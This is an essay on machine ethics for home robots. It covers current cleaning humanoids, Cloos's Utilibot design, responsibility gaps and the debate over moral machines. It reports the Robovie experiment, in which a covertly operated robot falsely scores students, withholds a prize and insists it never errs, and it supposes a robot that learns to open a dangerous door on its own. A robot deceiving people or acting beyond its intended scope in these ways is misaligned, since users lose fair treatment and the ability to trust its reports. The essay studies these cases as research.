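# Machine ethics for autonomous robots in the home

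## Home robots and the field of machine ethics

An autonomous mobile robot moves through its surroundings and chooses its own actions for at least part of a task. A home robot is one that does chores or keeps people company where they live. The familiar kind, the robot vacuum cleaner, is not new. *The Utilibot Project* (Cloos, 2005), which presented an early design for a household robot with built-in moral judgement, cited sales of 1.2 million domestic service robots as of 2003. A small robot vacuum that bumps into a table leg raises few moral questions, but an 80-kilogram machine that fries eggs and makes beds around people raises more, and such machines are now on the market. Machine ethics is the study of how to make a machine's own behaviour towards people morally acceptable.

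### What home robots can do in late 2026

Tau Robotics, a San Francisco startup, sends humanoid robots to clean homes. The service opened to selected applicants at the end of July 2026 at $30 an hour, according to ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026). CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reports that the pilot is open to 1,000 households and that each robot costs $50,000 to make. Technicians in virtual-reality goggles see the rooms through the robot's cameras, supervise it and take over when it gets stuck. They are remote operators, people who watch through a robot's cameras from elsewhere and can steer or stop it. Alexander Koch, Tau's co-founder and chief executive, told CBS News that the robot did not know how to walk upstairs or where to vacuum, and that humans mostly directed these tasks. He expects to phase the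 technicians out around 2028 or 2029.

By early November, Tau was charging $60 for a weekly cleaning by two robots, or $100 for a single visit, and had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings. These figures come from an MIT Technology Review reporter who booked the service without at first identifying as a journalist. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) relays the reporter's account. On the first visit, the robot struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly, and left before the hour was up. Tau blamed heat, which had shut down the remote operator's equipment. The second visit went better, though the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over.

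Cornelia Weinzierl, another Tau co-founder, told the magazine that the robot can already vacuum and mop without human help. Newsit's *Ρομπότ στο Σαν Φρανσίσκο κάνει σκούπισμα, σφουγγάρισμα και το σπίτι «λαμπίκο»*, a Greek relay of a Reuters report, similarly says that the robot cleans surfaces and floors by itself but needs the operator for the dishwasher, the beds, the toilet and the bathtub. Tau's machine is therefore autonomous when it does the floors, though that claim depends on the company's word, and close to remote-controlled for the rest of the visit.

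Neo, from the American company 1X, is for sale at $20,000 or by subscription at $499 a month. It stands 168 centimetres tall and weighs 30 kilograms. 1X (2026) announced in April that its Californian factory had begun full-scale production, that buyers had taken the first year's capacity of more than 10,000 robots in five days, and that the first customers would receive theirs during 2026. It is unclear whether any paying household has one yet. Live Science's *Would you trust a humanoid robot with your household chores?* described Neo in August as available, which may mean only that people can order it, and Smartmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech account, still refers to the first owners in the future tense.

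Those owners will get a robot that does basic chores alone. 1X blocks cooking at first, and for any unfamiliar task the owner books a session in which a company employee guides the robot by headset. The session also trains the robot's software. Owners will probably need many such sessions. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* reports that Neo completed no task on its own when the Wall Street Journal spent a day with it at 1X's headquarters in October 2025. Smartmania describes an early press trial in which Neo, with a human controlling every movement, took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and nearly fell while closing the dishwasher.

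The boldest claims come from UniX AI, a Chinese company whose robot Panther has two arms on a wheeled base. Live Science's *This humanoid robot does all your housework for you* describes a promotional video in which Panther makes a bed, fries an egg and cleans a toilet, and reports that commercial deliveries have started. R&D World's *UniX AI’s new robot can tackle your household chores* reports that the company also claims the first deployment of a mass-produced humanoid in a real home, after unscripted tests in unmodified households. All of these claims come from UniX AI, which is selling the robot and chose which attempts to show in the video.

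PrimeBOT, another Chinese firm, began delivering cheaper machines this autumn. It started handing over its Q1 and T1 personal robots in seven cities on 1 October, at prices from 19,999 yuan (about $3,000), and had built its 10,000th by early November (Global Times, *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*). Some makers offer robots for companionship instead of chores. UBTech's U1, which has silicone skin, is meant to keep people company at home (Chang, 2026, *UBTech launches lifelike humanoid robots built for companionship in China*). Most humanoids still work outside the home. The bank Barclays, cited by CBS News, put the number in use in 2025 at 15,000, with 90% of them in industrial settings.

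Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that humanoids are heavier than they look, can fall over and thrash about as they get up, and have grippers that can pinch a person who tries to lift the robot. He would keep them away from children. Tau says its operators watch the distance and can make the robot lie down on the floor. CBS News mentions no actual injuries, but the record is far too short to show that the robots are safe. By the usual statistical rule, no events in n trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 3/n. Even 200 cleanings without an injury would therefore be compatible with a rate of up to about one injury in 67 visits. A human was also steering for much of that time, so the figure would hardly apply to robots that work alone.

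### Why a home is hard for a robot

Tau says it has automated vacuuming and mopping, so mopping is a fair test of how much a home robot has to handle. Cloos also uses mopping as his example. A wet floor can make somebody fall, so the robot should mop when nobody is likely to cross the kitchen before the floor dries. He lists six properties of a home, taken from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook on artificial intelligence, each of which makes this harder.

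The kitchen is only partly observable. The robot's cameras show the tiles and the table, but not the daughter upstairs who is about to come down for a glass of water, or the worn soles of her grandfather's slippers.

The home is also uncertain, or "stochastic" in the textbook's term, meaning that the same action can lead to different results. A mopped patch of floor dries in ten minutes on a warm day but takes half an hour on a damp one. Cloos concludes that the robot cannot always determine what state it is in. In this example, it may be unable to tell whether the patch by the fridge is still wet.

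Mopping is sequential, because early choices limit later ones. If the robot starts at the door and works inwards, it ends up in the far corner with a wet floor between itself and anyone who calls for help. The kitchen is also dynamic, because it can change while the robot is still computing a route. If the dog tips over its water bowl during that time, the route is out of date.

Unlike positions on a chessboard, wetness, distance and walking speed vary continuously, so somebody has to decide at what point a damp floor counts as slippery. Several people also share the room and react to the robot and to one another. For example, a father who politely steps around the robot may step onto the wet part of the floor.

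Cloos suggests that the robot learn the household's foot traffic, read the user's calendar and, when in doubt, ask whether the user will go into the kitchen in the next twenty minutes. Asking takes little effort and is probably the best of these ideas, though the answer covers only the person who gives it. The example also shows that the moral part of a chore can lie in its timing, since a robot could move the mop perfectly and still leave someone with a broken hip by mopping at the wrong time.

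### What machine ethics studies

The writer Mitchell Waldrop coined the term "machine ethics" in a 1987 magazine article, and researchers first gathered in 2005 to discuss how to build an ethical dimension into autonomous systems. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) quote a common definition of the field as "concerned with the consequences of machine behavior toward human users and other machines". Their survey found only 49 papers, describing 48 ethical machines. They build on an older classification that divides the work into top-down systems, where designers start from an ethical theory; bottom-up systems, which learn from data; and hybrids of the two.

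Machine ethics is a different subject from the ethics of the people who build, sell and use machines. Goldberg points out that a cleaning robot's cameras may record the bills lying on a table. Whether Tau may train its software on that footage is a question about Tau's conduct, and it would be the same question if the camera sat on a shelf. Machine ethics covers what the robot itself does, such as whether it should keep mopping when a toddler comes through the door. The two subjects constantly overlap because people write the software, but answering a question in one does not settle the other.

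The philosopher James Moor distinguished four kinds of ethical agent, which Tolmeijer and colleagues summarise. An ethical-impact agent affects people morally just by doing its job. Tau's robot would qualify even if it only vacuumed, because human cleaners may lose work to it. It launched at $30 an hour, while a human cleaner in San Francisco averages $85, according to figures cited by Newsit. An implicit ethical agent has no ethics in its software, but its designers have built safety into it. Neo is a household example because its synthetic tendons limit the force it can exert by accident.

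An explicit ethical agent uses ethical knowledge to make decisions. Such a robot would store a premise like "preventing a fall matters more than cleaning the floor" and use it to decide whether to mop now. Cloos attempted to design a robot of this kind. A full ethical agent can make moral judgements and justify them, which at present only the people in the home can do.

The scheme is useful for a first sorting, but it has two problems. Tolmeijer and colleagues object that Moor never defines a moral agent, and that it is doubtful whether an autopilot, a standard example of the implicit kind, is an agent at all, so they write of "ethical machines" instead. The line between implicit and explicit has also become harder to draw since Moor's time. His test is whether one can find normative premises in a machine's programming or reasoning. Neo contains a large language model, and whatever such a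 model has learned about harm is stored in numerical weights where nobody can point to a premise, even if the model can produce a sentence about harm on request.

For a household, it may be more useful to define a robot's ethical capacity as the parts that detect morally relevant facts and use them to choose, change or refuse actions. A force limit does not qualify because it detects nothing. A sensor that stops the mop when a person steps into the doorway is a very small ethical capacity.

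### Asimov's laws and Gips's question

The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov wrote rules for robots long before anyone could build such machines. In his story "Runaround" (1942), a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with this first law, and it must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two laws.

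In *Towards the Ethical Robot*, Gips (1991) dismissed Asimov's laws as "laws for slaves." He wanted robots that behave more like equals and more like ethical people, and he asked what their top-level instructions should be instead. His objection will not persuade every buyer, since many want an obedient machine. But the first law also forbids a robot to let a person come to harm through inaction, and a robot that took this literally would have to take away household items as ordinary as a bread knife. Cloos reports that the roboticist Rodney Brooks conceded in 2002 that robots could not obey Asimov's laws, because nobody knew how to build one that could recognise "injury" or "harm" in real situations. A robot that finds a hazard on the kitchen floor may need to recognise harm that is ten minutes away and concerns a person who is not yet in the room.

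Gips considered the main families of ethical theory as possible bases for a robot's ethics. A robot that judges actions by their consequences would need a description of the present situation, a way to generate possible actions, a way to predict their consequences, and a method for scoring the results. He wrote the score as a weighted sum over people, Σ wᵢpᵢ, where pᵢ is the good or bad that befalls person i and wᵢ is how much that person counts. Suppose that mopping now is worth +2 to the owner, who has guests coming, and −3 to her father, who may slip. If both have a weight of 1, the sum is −1, so the robot waits if waiting scores zero. If the owner's weight stays at 1 but the father's is 0, the sum is +2 and the robot mops. The decision therefore depends on weights that somebody has to choose. Gips also saw "a tremendous problem of measurement" in the pᵢ, because nobody knows how to put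 two people's well-being on one scale.

Gips had more hope for rules, such as the ten proposed by the philosopher Bernard Gert, which include not causing pain, not deceiving and keeping promises. But these rules can conflict. For example, a robot that has promised to clean the floor by six may find that keeping the promise would endanger someone. Gips thought Gert's procedure for settling such conflicts was reasonable but hard to program. A third tradition concerns what character one should have, and Gips noted its affinity with neural networks, since both character and neural networks develop through training. He presented the paper as speculative and left his question open, adding that a robot able to reason about ethics might serve best as an adviser to people.

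### Accountability, responsibility and liability

A robot will sometimes hurt someone, whatever instructions it follows, and three words for what happens next are easy to confuse. Suppose a robot lifts a pan of hot water off the stove to drain pasta. A four-year-old runs in, the robot swerves, and the water scalds the child's foot.

A person or company is accountable for an action if others can demand that they explain it and face consequences for it. The parents can ask the manufacturer why the robot carried the pan with a child so close, and what its cameras picked up. The manufacturer is accountable if it has to answer, and has to withdraw the robot if its answer is bad.

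Moral responsibility depends on whether blame is fair, and fair blame requires some control over what happened and some ability to foresee it. A father who sent the robot to the stove while the children were chasing each other through the house may deserve some of the blame. An engineer who knew that the robot swerved when carrying full pans and shipped it anyway may also deserve some, as may a remote operator who was steering at the time. If none of them had enough control or foresight to be blamed fairly, the scald leaves a responsibility gap.

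Liability is the legal duty to pay for or repair a harm, and it can exist without blame. In many countries, a court can make a manufacturer pay for a defective product without proof that anyone was careless. A family harmed by a defective home robot can therefore be compensated while the responsibility gap remains, because the payment does not establish who, if anyone, is to blame.

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, whom Tolmeijer and colleagues quote, use these words differently. They count an agent as morally accountable for an event if the agent is its source and the event is open to moral judgement. To be responsible as well, the agent must have the right intentional states. By that definition, the robot is accountable for the scald without anyone having to explain it, but it is not responsible. This is of little use to the parents, because a robot has no money, licence or reputation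 of its own to lose. The consequences have to reach a person or a company, and the most the robot can contribute is a reliable record of what it did.

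## Why handing over chores calls for accountable machines

Machine ethicists have wanted more from a robot than a reliable record. Cloos builds his case for a moral home robot on a principle that he credits to a 2004 paper by Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen: as people hand over more responsibilities to machines, the machines must become more accountable. He adds several claims about robots and homes. Put in order, they make an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

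1. People are handing responsibilities to machines, and in the home these include chores that can hurt someone.
2. A robot that learns, in a home that keeps changing, will behave in ways that its program does not reveal.
3. The home is a dangerous place even without a robot in it.
4. Safety rules fixed in advance cannot cover everything that such a robot may do there.
5. The robot must therefore be able to judge its actions as they arise, by what they may do to people.

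### Learning robots in dangerous homes

The chores now passing to machines can include less obvious duties besides the physical work. Someone who mops a kitchen also watches for people who might walk through it. When a robot does the mopping, somebody or something still has to keep watch. During a Tau cleaning, the remote operator still does part of this.

Cloos points out that a mobile robot differs from an appliance because it adapts to its surroundings and learns new tasks. Its new behaviour comes from interacting with the home, so an engineer cannot find it by reading the program. Suppose a robot learns that the kitchen floor dries faster when the cellar door is open, and starts opening the door after every mopping, though nothing in its code refers to cellar doors. A guest looking for the bathroom in the dark could then fall down the stairs.

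Cloos overstates the point, though, when he says that nobody can predict such behaviour from the programming. Engineers may be unable to predict which habits a robot will form but still know some things it cannot do. For example, a robot whose arm cannot turn a door handle will not open the cellar door, whatever it learns. His most alarming example is also speculative. Two roboticists, Alexander Stoytchev and Ronald Arkin, had used "frustration" to make a robot break off its task and "anger" to make it warn a person away. Cloos worried that a robot with such motivations, if it also learned by imitating people, might pick up threatening behaviour in an abusive household, but he reports no robot that has done so.

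To show that homes are dangerous, he cites 12 million nonfatal unintentional injuries a year in American homes, where the main causes of accidental death are falls, poisoning, and fires and burns. The figure comes from a 2004 publication, and almost none of those homes had a robot. It shows how much can go wrong around a household robot, but not how much harm the robot would cause or prevent. A robot that wiped up spills promptly might even reduce the number of injuries.

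The United States had about 290 million people at the time, so 12 million injuries come to about one a year for every 24 people, or one every six years in a household of four. A robot that had to learn about household dangers from accidents in its own home would therefore take years to learn each one, and someone would be hurt each time. A home robot needs to arrive with this knowledge, whether as rules or in some more flexible form.

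### Care-O-bot and safety through morality

Engineers had already proposed rules. Cloos describes the built-in safeguards of Care-O-bot, a mobile robot designed to help elderly and disabled people at home. It had duplicates of its critical sensors, so that it could still sense its surroundings if one failed. Its designers assessed in advance what would happen if a system failed, and restricted the robot's movements during certain actions. These measures suit accidents in which a robot hits a person, which safety engineers knew well from factories.

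Cloos calls this "hard coding" safety and rejects it as a long-term solution for increasingly autonomous robots. He wants a robot that can decide, whatever the task, which action best promotes human safety. His examples do not quite show that such a robot is needed. When his proposed robot, the Utilibot, makes tea, it has to check that no burner is still on and no gas is leaking. A fixed rule could require the same check after every use of the stove, and would probably be more reliable than a robot that works out the danger afresh each time.

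Fixed rules work badly when following them defeats their purpose. Suppose a robot must freeze whenever a person comes within half a metre. The rule is sensible while the robot is carrying a knife. But if the kitchen fills with smoke while the robot stands in the doorway, the same rule makes it block the way out. An engineer can add an exception for smoke, and another for a person who has fainted against the robot, but the list of exceptions has no obvious end.

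Cloos calls his alternative "safety through morality." He thinks a robot can begin to act ethically before anyone knows how to make it understand ethical principles. He borrows the reasoning from Brooks, who in the 1980s built robot behaviour out of simple reactive controllers that were each "dumb" but together produced behaviour that looked intelligent. Cloos argues that if robots could act intelligently without full understanding, they may also be able to act morally without it. Instead of an abstract concept of harm, he gives the robot things it can measure, such as a person's pulse and blood pressure, and has it prefer actions that are likely to keep the body working properly.

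Cloos contrasts this with the laissez-faire view that safety problems will resolve themselves as robots improve. He expects robots to acquire a moral capacity, like any other capacity, only if people deliberately build it. That seems right, but "morality" is too broad a term for a system that monitors vital signs. Such a robot would have no reason to knock before entering the bathroom if entering didn't affect anyone's pulse.

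A robot can also have both built-in safeguards and moral judgement, though Cloos treats them as alternatives. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), where each author replies separately to critics of machine ethics, Adam Poulsen describes a self-driving wheelchair that has both. Proximity sensors stop it before it hits anything. Within that limit, it can let an impatient rider take over the steering, because the rider values independence. If the rider is about to hit someone, the wheelchair locks the controls and drives itself again.

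### What an accountable machine would be

The argument's conclusion is that a robot must judge its own actions, but the principle behind it is that the robot must be accountable, which may be a different requirement. An accountable machine could be one that applies standards to its own actions, one that can explain them, or one that bears the blame when they go wrong.

Cloos's premises support the demand for standards most strongly. If a robot may do something new in a dangerous room, something has to check the action before it hurts anyone. But the premises do not show that the robot itself must do the checking, because a remote operator could do it. Ruling out a remote operator requires a further premise, that people are too slow, too inattentive or too few.

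Speed is the clearest reason to put at least the quickest checks on board the robot, because a child running at two metres a second covers two metres in the second an operator takes to see the picture and react. Ben Byford, writing with Poulsen and colleagues, cites research on self-driving cars according to which it is overly optimistic to expect passengers to stay alert, and an operator watching a robot fold towels may do no better. His co-authors Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson point to the shortage of people for jobs such as helping an elderly person who wants to stay at home.

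The argument also gives some support to the demand for an account. If people can't tell from a robot's program why it acted, those who have to answer for its behaviour need another way to find out. After the guest's fall, the manufacturer could hardly explain the open cellar door without data on when the habit began and what had reinforced it. A log could supply this data, and the argument does not require the robot to explain itself in conversation.

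An account is also of little use to someone who cannot assess it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes American judges who consulted risk scores in sentencing without fully understanding how a proprietary algorithm calculated them. A family with a home robot would be in much the same position.

None of the premises supports blaming the robot. A storm is also unpredictable and dangerous, but nobody thinks it deserves blame. The argument starts from the Andersons' principle, but in their reply to critics they write that robots lack the qualities that make people responsible, and that blame should go to the designers and builders.

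Philosophers disagree about whether a robot could deserve blame. Someone might argue that a machine that responds to moral reasons and changes after criticism does everything a responsible person does. *Moral zombies*, a paper that denies that algorithms are moral agents, replies that engineers may never build a full equivalent. *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* challenges the usual view that robots cannot be responsible in the way adults are. But this debate is about what robots are like, and it doesn't depend on whether people hand chores to them.

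### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that when a robot cannot bear the blame, people sometimes cannot fairly bear it either. Fair blame requires control, foresight and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, free choice. Matthias based his argument on control, reasoning that as people lose the ability to direct or correct a machine, it becomes less reasonable to hold them responsible for what it does.

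In the case of the cellar door, the engineers chose how the robot would learn, but not what it learned. The owner never asked for an open door, and no remote operator was connected. On Matthias's view, blaming any of them for the guest's broken leg would be unjust, and blaming the robot would break with traditional ways of assigning responsibility, which leaves a responsibility gap.

In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and exaggerated claims of reliability all played a part, and the investigators found it hard to blame a single person. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, which is different from not knowing who did what. Many of the people involved could have acted differently, so they shared the blame. One operator had seen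 so many cryptic error messages that she tended to ignore them, and remote operators of home robots could easily fall into the same habit.

Hew (2015), in *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies*, argues that there is no gap because people keep all of the responsibility. He traces a robot's rules back to whatever supplied them, then to whatever supplied that supplier's rules, and so on. A system may have several suppliers, so several chains can start from the robot. If every chain reaches, after a finite number of steps, a human who is external to the earlier links, then the robot is not a moral agent, and Hew assigns responsibility to the humans at the ends of the chains.

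The chain is short for a mousetrap, because people designed, built and set it. For the cellar-door robot, S is the program that currently controls the robot, including its habit. S′ is the learning program that produced the habit, and S″ is the group of engineers who wrote S′. Learning has changed S but left S′ as the engineers wrote it, so the chain ends with them.

Hew applies the same reasoning to neural networks trained by people. The 1X employees who help train Neo's software by guiding it through unfamiliar tasks would presumably count among the suppliers of its rules. Adding more machines to the chain changes nothing, because the rules still come from people in the end. A machine could escape this only if a system rewrote the mechanism that supplies its own rules, forming a loop that never leads back to an outside human. Hew does not call this impossible, but he thinks it lies beyond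 foreseeable technology.

The test gives a good reason not to blame the robot, but a weaker reason to blame people. Hew's separate proposal to hold humans responsible assumes that if the robot has none of the blame, people must have all of it, but some harms are nobody's fault. Tracing the habit back to the engineers shows that they helped to cause it. Matthias can accept this, because he was asking whether they had control over it.

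Hew has a better reply. He accepts that learning machines are unpredictable but assigns some of the responsibility to the people who choose to build or use them. The manufacturer could not foresee this particular cellar door, but it could foresee that a robot free to open doors would eventually open a dangerous one, and it could have restricted which doors the robot opened. Foreseeing the kind of accident is often enough for blame. The responsibility gap then shrinks to kinds of harm that nobody could have expected, and each such accident makes the next one easier to expect. Technology and Society's *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* advises designers to divide tasks between people and machines so that people can be responsible for the result.

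### Whom people blame

People may blame the robot, regardless of who is at fault. *Coding Manual for the Study* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment they published in 2012, in which 40 undergraduates each spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. Someone elsewhere secretly controlled its speech and movement. To make the robot seem sociable, the script had it shake hands, talk about a bonsai tree and compliment the student.

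Each student then played a scavenger hunt, with a $20 prize for identifying seven items within two minutes. The researchers had made the game easy enough for everyone to find more than seven, but Robovie announced that the student had found only five and refused to award the prize. No experimenter was in the room. If the student objected, Robovie insisted that it never made such mistakes. The researchers then interviewed the student for 50 minutes, and also asked about a human who had done the same thing and a vending machine that had kept a customer's change.

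Of the 40 students, 65% held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. As a group, they considered the human more accountable than Robovie and the vending machine less accountable. Some accused Robovie of lying or cheating, according to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012). Ackerman reports in *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots* that half thought Robovie was conscious, though only about 30% thought it had emotions.

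With a sample of 40, the 95% confidence interval for that 65% runs from about 50% to 78%, and undergraduates are not typical owners of home robots. The script may also have raised the figure. Kahn and colleagues list "claiming responsibility" and "asserting authority" among Robovie's planned behaviours, and Time magazine quotes it telling a student "I am responsible", which a vending machine does not say. It is therefore hard to tell how much the students were judging the robot's nature rather than accepting what it said about itself.

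They also blamed the wrong party, since the researchers had planned the false score and a hidden person delivered it through the robot. The result is not evidence against Hew, but it suggests a risk for homes whose robots have remote operators. When Tau's robot knocks over a lamp, a resident may not know whether software or a technician was moving the arm. If people tend to blame the robot in front of them, the technician and the company may escape questions they ought to answer.

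The psychologist Yochanan Bigman and his colleagues argue that people are more likely to hold a machine responsible if they believe it has capacities such as autonomy, according to Neuroscience News' *When robots commit wrongdoing, people may incorrectly assign the blame*. If this is right, a company that advertises its robot as autonomous may also be diverting blame from itself. Neither source, however, measures blame for an accident with a home robot. Kahn and colleagues mention a domestic robot that breaks a family heirloom, but only to motivate their question. Losing $20 in a game is also much less serious than a scalded foot.

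### The dispute over building moral machines

Some critics would rather that nobody built moral robots. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) examine machine ethicists' reasons for building them and find all of them inadequate. They define an artificial moral agent as a robot that reasons morally without live human input and whose reasoning goes beyond safety and security, which excludes the doorway sensor that stops a mop.

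Machine ethicists have called such robots inevitable. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine, like a therapy dog in a care home, can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. Their main example is Corti, a system that listens to emergency calls and estimates the risk that the caller is having a heart attack, but the human operator still decides what to do.

Fabio Fossa, another of Poulsen's co-authors, objects that Corti is not autonomous and so proves little. He argues that if a task requires moral judgement when a person does it, handing it over completely to a machine also hands over a moral role. One could forbid the handover, or program the machine to stop whenever a moral question arises, but a machine that kept stopping would lose its appeal. Tau's robot resembles Corti as long as technicians make the difficult decisions, but Fossa's point will apply to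 it if Tau phases them out as planned.

Still, this makes moral robots necessary only for people who choose full automation, and they can choose otherwise. Alan Winfield, a roboticist and co-author, agrees with the critics that robots with explicit moral reasoning are not inevitable. Even if they were, that would be a poor reason to build them, since people can regret things they could not prevent.

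The critics argue that preventing harm does not justify giving robots ethics, although it sounds like a better reason. Lawn mowers have guards and lift doors have sensors, and nobody has proposed giving either of them ethics. If every device that could cause harm needed moral reasoning, and harm included the misuse of personal data, then televisions and kettles would need it too. The critics also complain that the word "moral" encourages people to believe that a robot cares about them. The Andersons share part of this worry, since they think it wrong to fool children or frail people into believing that a robot has feelings for them.

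The Andersons insist that acting well involves more than avoiding harm. A robot looking after a young child might rightly push the child to the ground to stop him running in front of a car. A rule against rough contact would forbid this. Poulsen's principle that built-in safety always comes first seems to forbid it too, so the defenders of machine ethics disagree on this point.

The Andersons are right that the best action can break a safety rule, but a robot needs very good perception before anyone should let it break one. Suppose that a real emergency occurs once in 1,000 hours near a road and that the robot recognises it every time, but that it also mistakes an ordinary moment for an emergency once in 100 hours. It will then push the child down needlessly ten times for every rescue.

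The argument from complexity is closest to Cloos's. According to this argument, robots need moral competence to govern themselves because they are becoming too complicated for engineers to foresee everything they will do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that people can restrict where an unpredictable machine operates. AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, can do no harm on a Go board, even though its designers may not know its next move.

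Restricting what a robot does can work in a kitchen too, although a kitchen is much less contained than a Go board. 1X already does this by blocking Neo from cooking at first. The robot then does fewer chores, and owners will probably want the restrictions lifted. Poulsen and colleagues list all but one of the critics' seven headings, omitting complexity. Byford comes nearest to an answer when he warns that a machine with safety features alone may do nothing in a situation that its code does not cover. Doing nothing is often the best response, but not when the kitchen is filling with smoke.

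The critics question whether moral reasoning would make people trust robots more. They ask whether people should trust the algorithm, its designers, or the development process. For these they recommend openness about how the algorithm works, a code of conduct and certification, none of which requires a robot that reasons morally. This seems right, but they go too far in calling it inconsistent to expect a machine to be both unpredictable and trustworthy. They accept that one may trust an unpredictable person, and a robot whose next move nobody can predict may still have firm limits on its force and speed.

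Another proposed benefit is that a moral robot could refuse to take part in wrongdoing. The critics reply that it is often unclear what counts as misuse. If an elderly man asks for a fourth glass of wine, it is hard to say whether a good robot would respect his wishes or protect his health. But this difficulty does not mean that a robot should help with a burglary, as the robot does in *Robot & Frank*, the film the critics use to introduce the issue.

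Some machine ethicists go further and expect robots to reason about morality better than people do, because robots would be impartial and would never tire. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that "better" assumes a known moral standard, which philosophers do not have. They add that moral judgement may require emotions, and that people who leave moral decisions to machines may lose the skill of making them. The Andersons answer that feelings often lead people to behave badly, and that a robot only needs to recognise feelings, not have them. A home robot could be worth having even if it reasons about morality no better than people do. For example, it could prevent falls by constantly checking for wet floors, even if it could not resolve harder moral questions.

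The last reason for building moral machines is that people would learn about morality by doing so. The critics doubt this, because human moral judgement depends heavily on emotion, irrelevant features of the situation and evolutionary history, while machine ethicists mostly program ethical theories. Winfield considers the research worthwhile as science, because experiments can show whether simple moral behaviour can be modelled on a computer. He remains sceptical about using such machines in the real world, so his reason supports laboratory research but not buying a moral machine for the home.

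Van Wynsberghe and Robbins end by calling for a moratorium on selling robots that claim to have ethical reasoning skills. Winfield replied in 2019 that this was premature, because only a handful of laboratory prototypes existed and commercial development had not begun. Another weakness is that the moratorium depends on what the seller claims. A manufacturer could comply by selling the same robot as merely safe, which is the word the two critics would prefer.

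## Choosing the action with the best expected effect on health

Cloos designed the Utilibot to be safe by acting morally. It would mop the floor, make tea and wipe the kitchen counter for one person, and watch that person for signs of a medical emergency. The robot exists only as a design, which Tolmeijer and colleagues call a realistic thought experiment, but the design is detailed enough to calculate what the robot would do for a given set of numbers.

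Cloos bases the robot's choices on act utilitarianism, the theory that an action is right if no alternative would produce more total well-being. In the first version, only vital signs count as well-being. The user wears a wireless monitor, such as one developed by NASA, that transmits blood pressure, temperature, breathing, blood oxygen and the heart's electrical activity (an electrocardiogram, or ECG). The robot combines iRobot's Scooba floor mop with an oxygen tank, a breathing mask, a scanner that identifies household products, and sensors for dangers such as carbon monoxide.

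Software called the Wellnet chooses the robot's actions. Its User Network estimates the person's state of health, and its Environment Network estimates the dangers in the house. The Decision Network adds the actions available to the robot and a score for each possible result. The Wellnet Planner uses all this to work out what to do in every situation the robot may enter.

### Estimating the user's health

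The User Network is a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of causes and effects with a table of probabilities for each variable. For example, an arrow runs from high blood pressure to stroke, and another from stroke to numbness. The table for stroke gives the probability of a stroke for every combination of its causes. Designers would fill in the tables from medical statistics and expert advice, then adjust them to the user's answers to a medical questionnaire. Cloos cites figures showing that high blood pressure multiplies the risk of stroke by four and that atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, multiplies it by about five. The table needs a separate entry for users with both conditions, because their risk is not necessarily twenty times the normal one.

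A dynamic Bayesian network repeats the diagram for successive moments and links each copy to the next. It has a set of starting probabilities and two models. The transition model gives the chance that a person who is healthy at one moment will be having a stroke at the next. The sensor model gives the chance of a particular reading in each state of health. If xₜ is the person's state at time t and eₜ is the sensor reading, the standard update is:

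P(xₜ₊₁ | e₁, …, eₜ₊₁) ∝ P(eₜ₊₁ | xₜ₊₁) × Σ P(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ) P(xₜ | e₁, …, eₜ)

The sum over the possible earlier states gives the predicted probability of each new state before the reading arrives. The factor in front multiplies that probability by how well the state fits the reading. The sign ∝ means that the results must still be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose that the user has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a stroke in any given hour, which is nearly 9% a year and a high risk. Suppose also that the monitor raises the alarm in 95% of strokes, and in 1% of hours without one. The chance of a true alarm in a given hour is 0.00001 × 0.95 = 0.0000095, and the chance of a false one is 0.99999 × 0.01 = 0.0099999. Dividing the first figure by the sum of the two gives about 0.00095, so only about 1 alarm in 1,050 is real. The robot would raise about 88 false alarms a year, or one every four days, while the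 user would have a stroke on average once in eleven years.

Besides using the monitor, Cloos's robot can look for visible symptoms and ask questions. For a stroke, Resuscitation Council UK's *First aid guidelines* (2025) recommend a check such as FAST, which stands for face, arm, speech and time. Suppose that 90% of people having a stroke fail such a check, and 2% of other people do. If the user fails it after an alarm, the chance of a stroke rises from about 0.1% to about 4%, or 1 in 24. This assumes that errors in the check are independent of errors in the monitor.

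Cloos notes that many people have strokes in their sleep. The robot can't test the speech of someone who is asleep, so it would have to wake them for the check. With eight hours of sleep a night and the same 1% rate, it would wake a healthy person about 29 times a year, and many users would probably take the monitor off.

The tests that Cloos proposes would not reveal this problem. He suggests feeding the robot simulated ECG readings and having the user act out the symptoms of a stroke, which would measure how many strokes the robot catches but not how often it raises false alarms during ordinary life. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 hours to about 1 in 100,000 hours. By the 3/n rule, showing a rate that low would take about 300,000 hours without a false alarm, which is 34 years of monitoring one person or one year of monitoring 34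 people.

The method of calculation can also miss a stroke. An exact update is slow when a network has many variables, so Cloos uses particle filtering. The software keeps a large set of simulated copies of the user, called particles, and advances each one in time using the transition model. It gives more weight to the particles that fit the new reading and draws the next set in proportion to those weights. The estimated probability of a stroke is the share of particles that are having one.

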